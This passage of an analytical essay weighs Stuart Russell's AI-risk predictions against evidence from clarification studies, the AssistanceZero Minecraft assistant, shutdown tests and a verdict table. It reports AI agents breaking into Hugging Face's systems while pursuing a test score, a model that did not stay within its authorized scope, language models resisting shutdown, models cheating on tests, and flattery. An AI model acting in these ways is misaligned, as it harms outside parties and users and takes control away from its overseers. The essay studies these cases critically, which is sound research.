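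*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests (2025)* found that people also seldom asked for clarification when language was ambiguous, and that the ambiguity usually seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. Models designed to reason before answering asked more questions than other models.

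Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful and gives models no reason to reveal their doubts. If they are right, their results support Russell's criticism of current training but are not evidence that his alternative would work better.

Coding agents ask questions much more often. In a study of real use that Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. These questions matter more because people supervise difficult work less closely. On Anthropic's public API, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

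An assistance game would predict more questions on harder tasks, since more is unclear and mistakes have worse consequences. But Claude would also ask more questions on these tasks if training had taught it to ask during long tasks, whether or not it was unsure. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent pairs of equally complex tasks, one clear and one ambiguous, and varying whether the user's answer would change the work. An agent that asks because it needs to know should ask mainly when the task is ambiguous and the answer matters.

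The best evidence about machines designed on Russell's principles still comes from Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 arrangements of blocks. The assistant predicts the plan and the player's next moves from the player's actions so far, then searches ahead for useful actions. With a simulated player, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved only 4 actions. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert, and were impressed that it could learn from a correction and remove other misplaced blocks itself. The team, which included Russell and Dragan, did not compare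 it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, because that method is hard to apply to the game. The study shows that a machine uncertain about its goal can still give useful help in a complicated setting. However, the assistant could not ask questions in words and had no off switch, so the study does not test whether such a machine would accept being stopped.

In the shutdown tests, language models resisted more often when their instructions were less clear, whereas Russell expects uncertainty to make a machine defer. The results don't necessarily contradict his theory, because the models lacked the reason to defer that an assistance game provides. Russell's machine would treat a shutdown warning as evidence of what the person wants and leave the decision to her. The language models often settled the conflict between their instructions themselves, in favor of the math problems.

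Russell wants more than uncertainty to stop today's agents. According to ERR, one of his main points is that AI agents need a universal off switch, with a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model cannot crack, disable or delete when it copies itself. Carey and other critics of the off-switch theorem wanted a similar separate safeguard.

### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

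The break-in fits the first prediction well, since the agents pursued the score beyond the limits of the test and harmed an outside company. The break-in also fits Russell's broader point about instrumental goals, because information about the scoring would help with almost any task in the test. However, OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so breaking into a computer system was close to what it had asked them to do. Redwood Research rejected that as a full explanation in the title of its analysis, "The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just following instructions".

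The timing supports Russell's reply to LeCun that developers often correct their mistakes too late. The attack ended on July 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a faulty model is the kind of correction LeCun and Brooks expected developers to make, but it depended on the tests catching the fault.

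InternetUA says that Russell considered the outcome natural. He described misalignment as a system pursuing some goal without producing a result that suits people's interests. By that definition, an assistant that misunderstands its instructions and one that seeks power are both misaligned, so the shelving is much better evidence for his general warning than for any particular cause. A model could exceed its authority because training rewarded results too strongly, because nobody had made the limits clear, or because it was playing the role of a determined hacker. OpenAI could help identify the cause by publishing the tests, the instructions and the model's reasoning, and by showing whether clearer limits removed the behavior.

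### Verdicts

Russell can be right about what a system does and wrong about why, so the verdicts cover both.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a stated measure brings unwanted shortcuts | Despite a general warning, four models cheated in 12% to 25% of runs and a fifth in 60%. METR's score for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. | Confirmed. Training to pass tests is a likely cause, but the models do not act like maximizers of a fixed score. | Models trained just as hard on tests that almost never exploit loopholes their developers did not know about |
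| Systems with goals resist shutdown | Three models resisted in 88% to 95% of Palisade's runs. The clearest instructions reduced this to 2% or less. | Partly confirmed. Models often protect an unfinished task, but usually give way to a clear instruction. | For: resistance in real work despite clear instructions. Against: reliable compliance on long tasks without special instructions. |
| Learning from approval gives people what they approve, not what is good for them | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. In experiments, people preferred flattery that made them less willing to repair relationships. | Confirmed, largely for the reason Russell gave | A long trial in which assistants trained on immediate ratings left users as well off as assistants trained on how users fared months later |
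| Machines uncertain about preferences ask and defer | Older chatbots asked about 5% of ambiguous questions at most. Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on its hardest tasks. AssistanceZero helped Minecraft players. | Untested in language models. Minecraft supports the claim about helpfulness, not the one about shutdown. | A language model trained in an assistance game that asks when the answer matters, and that either accepts or resists shutdown when it is confident and wrong |
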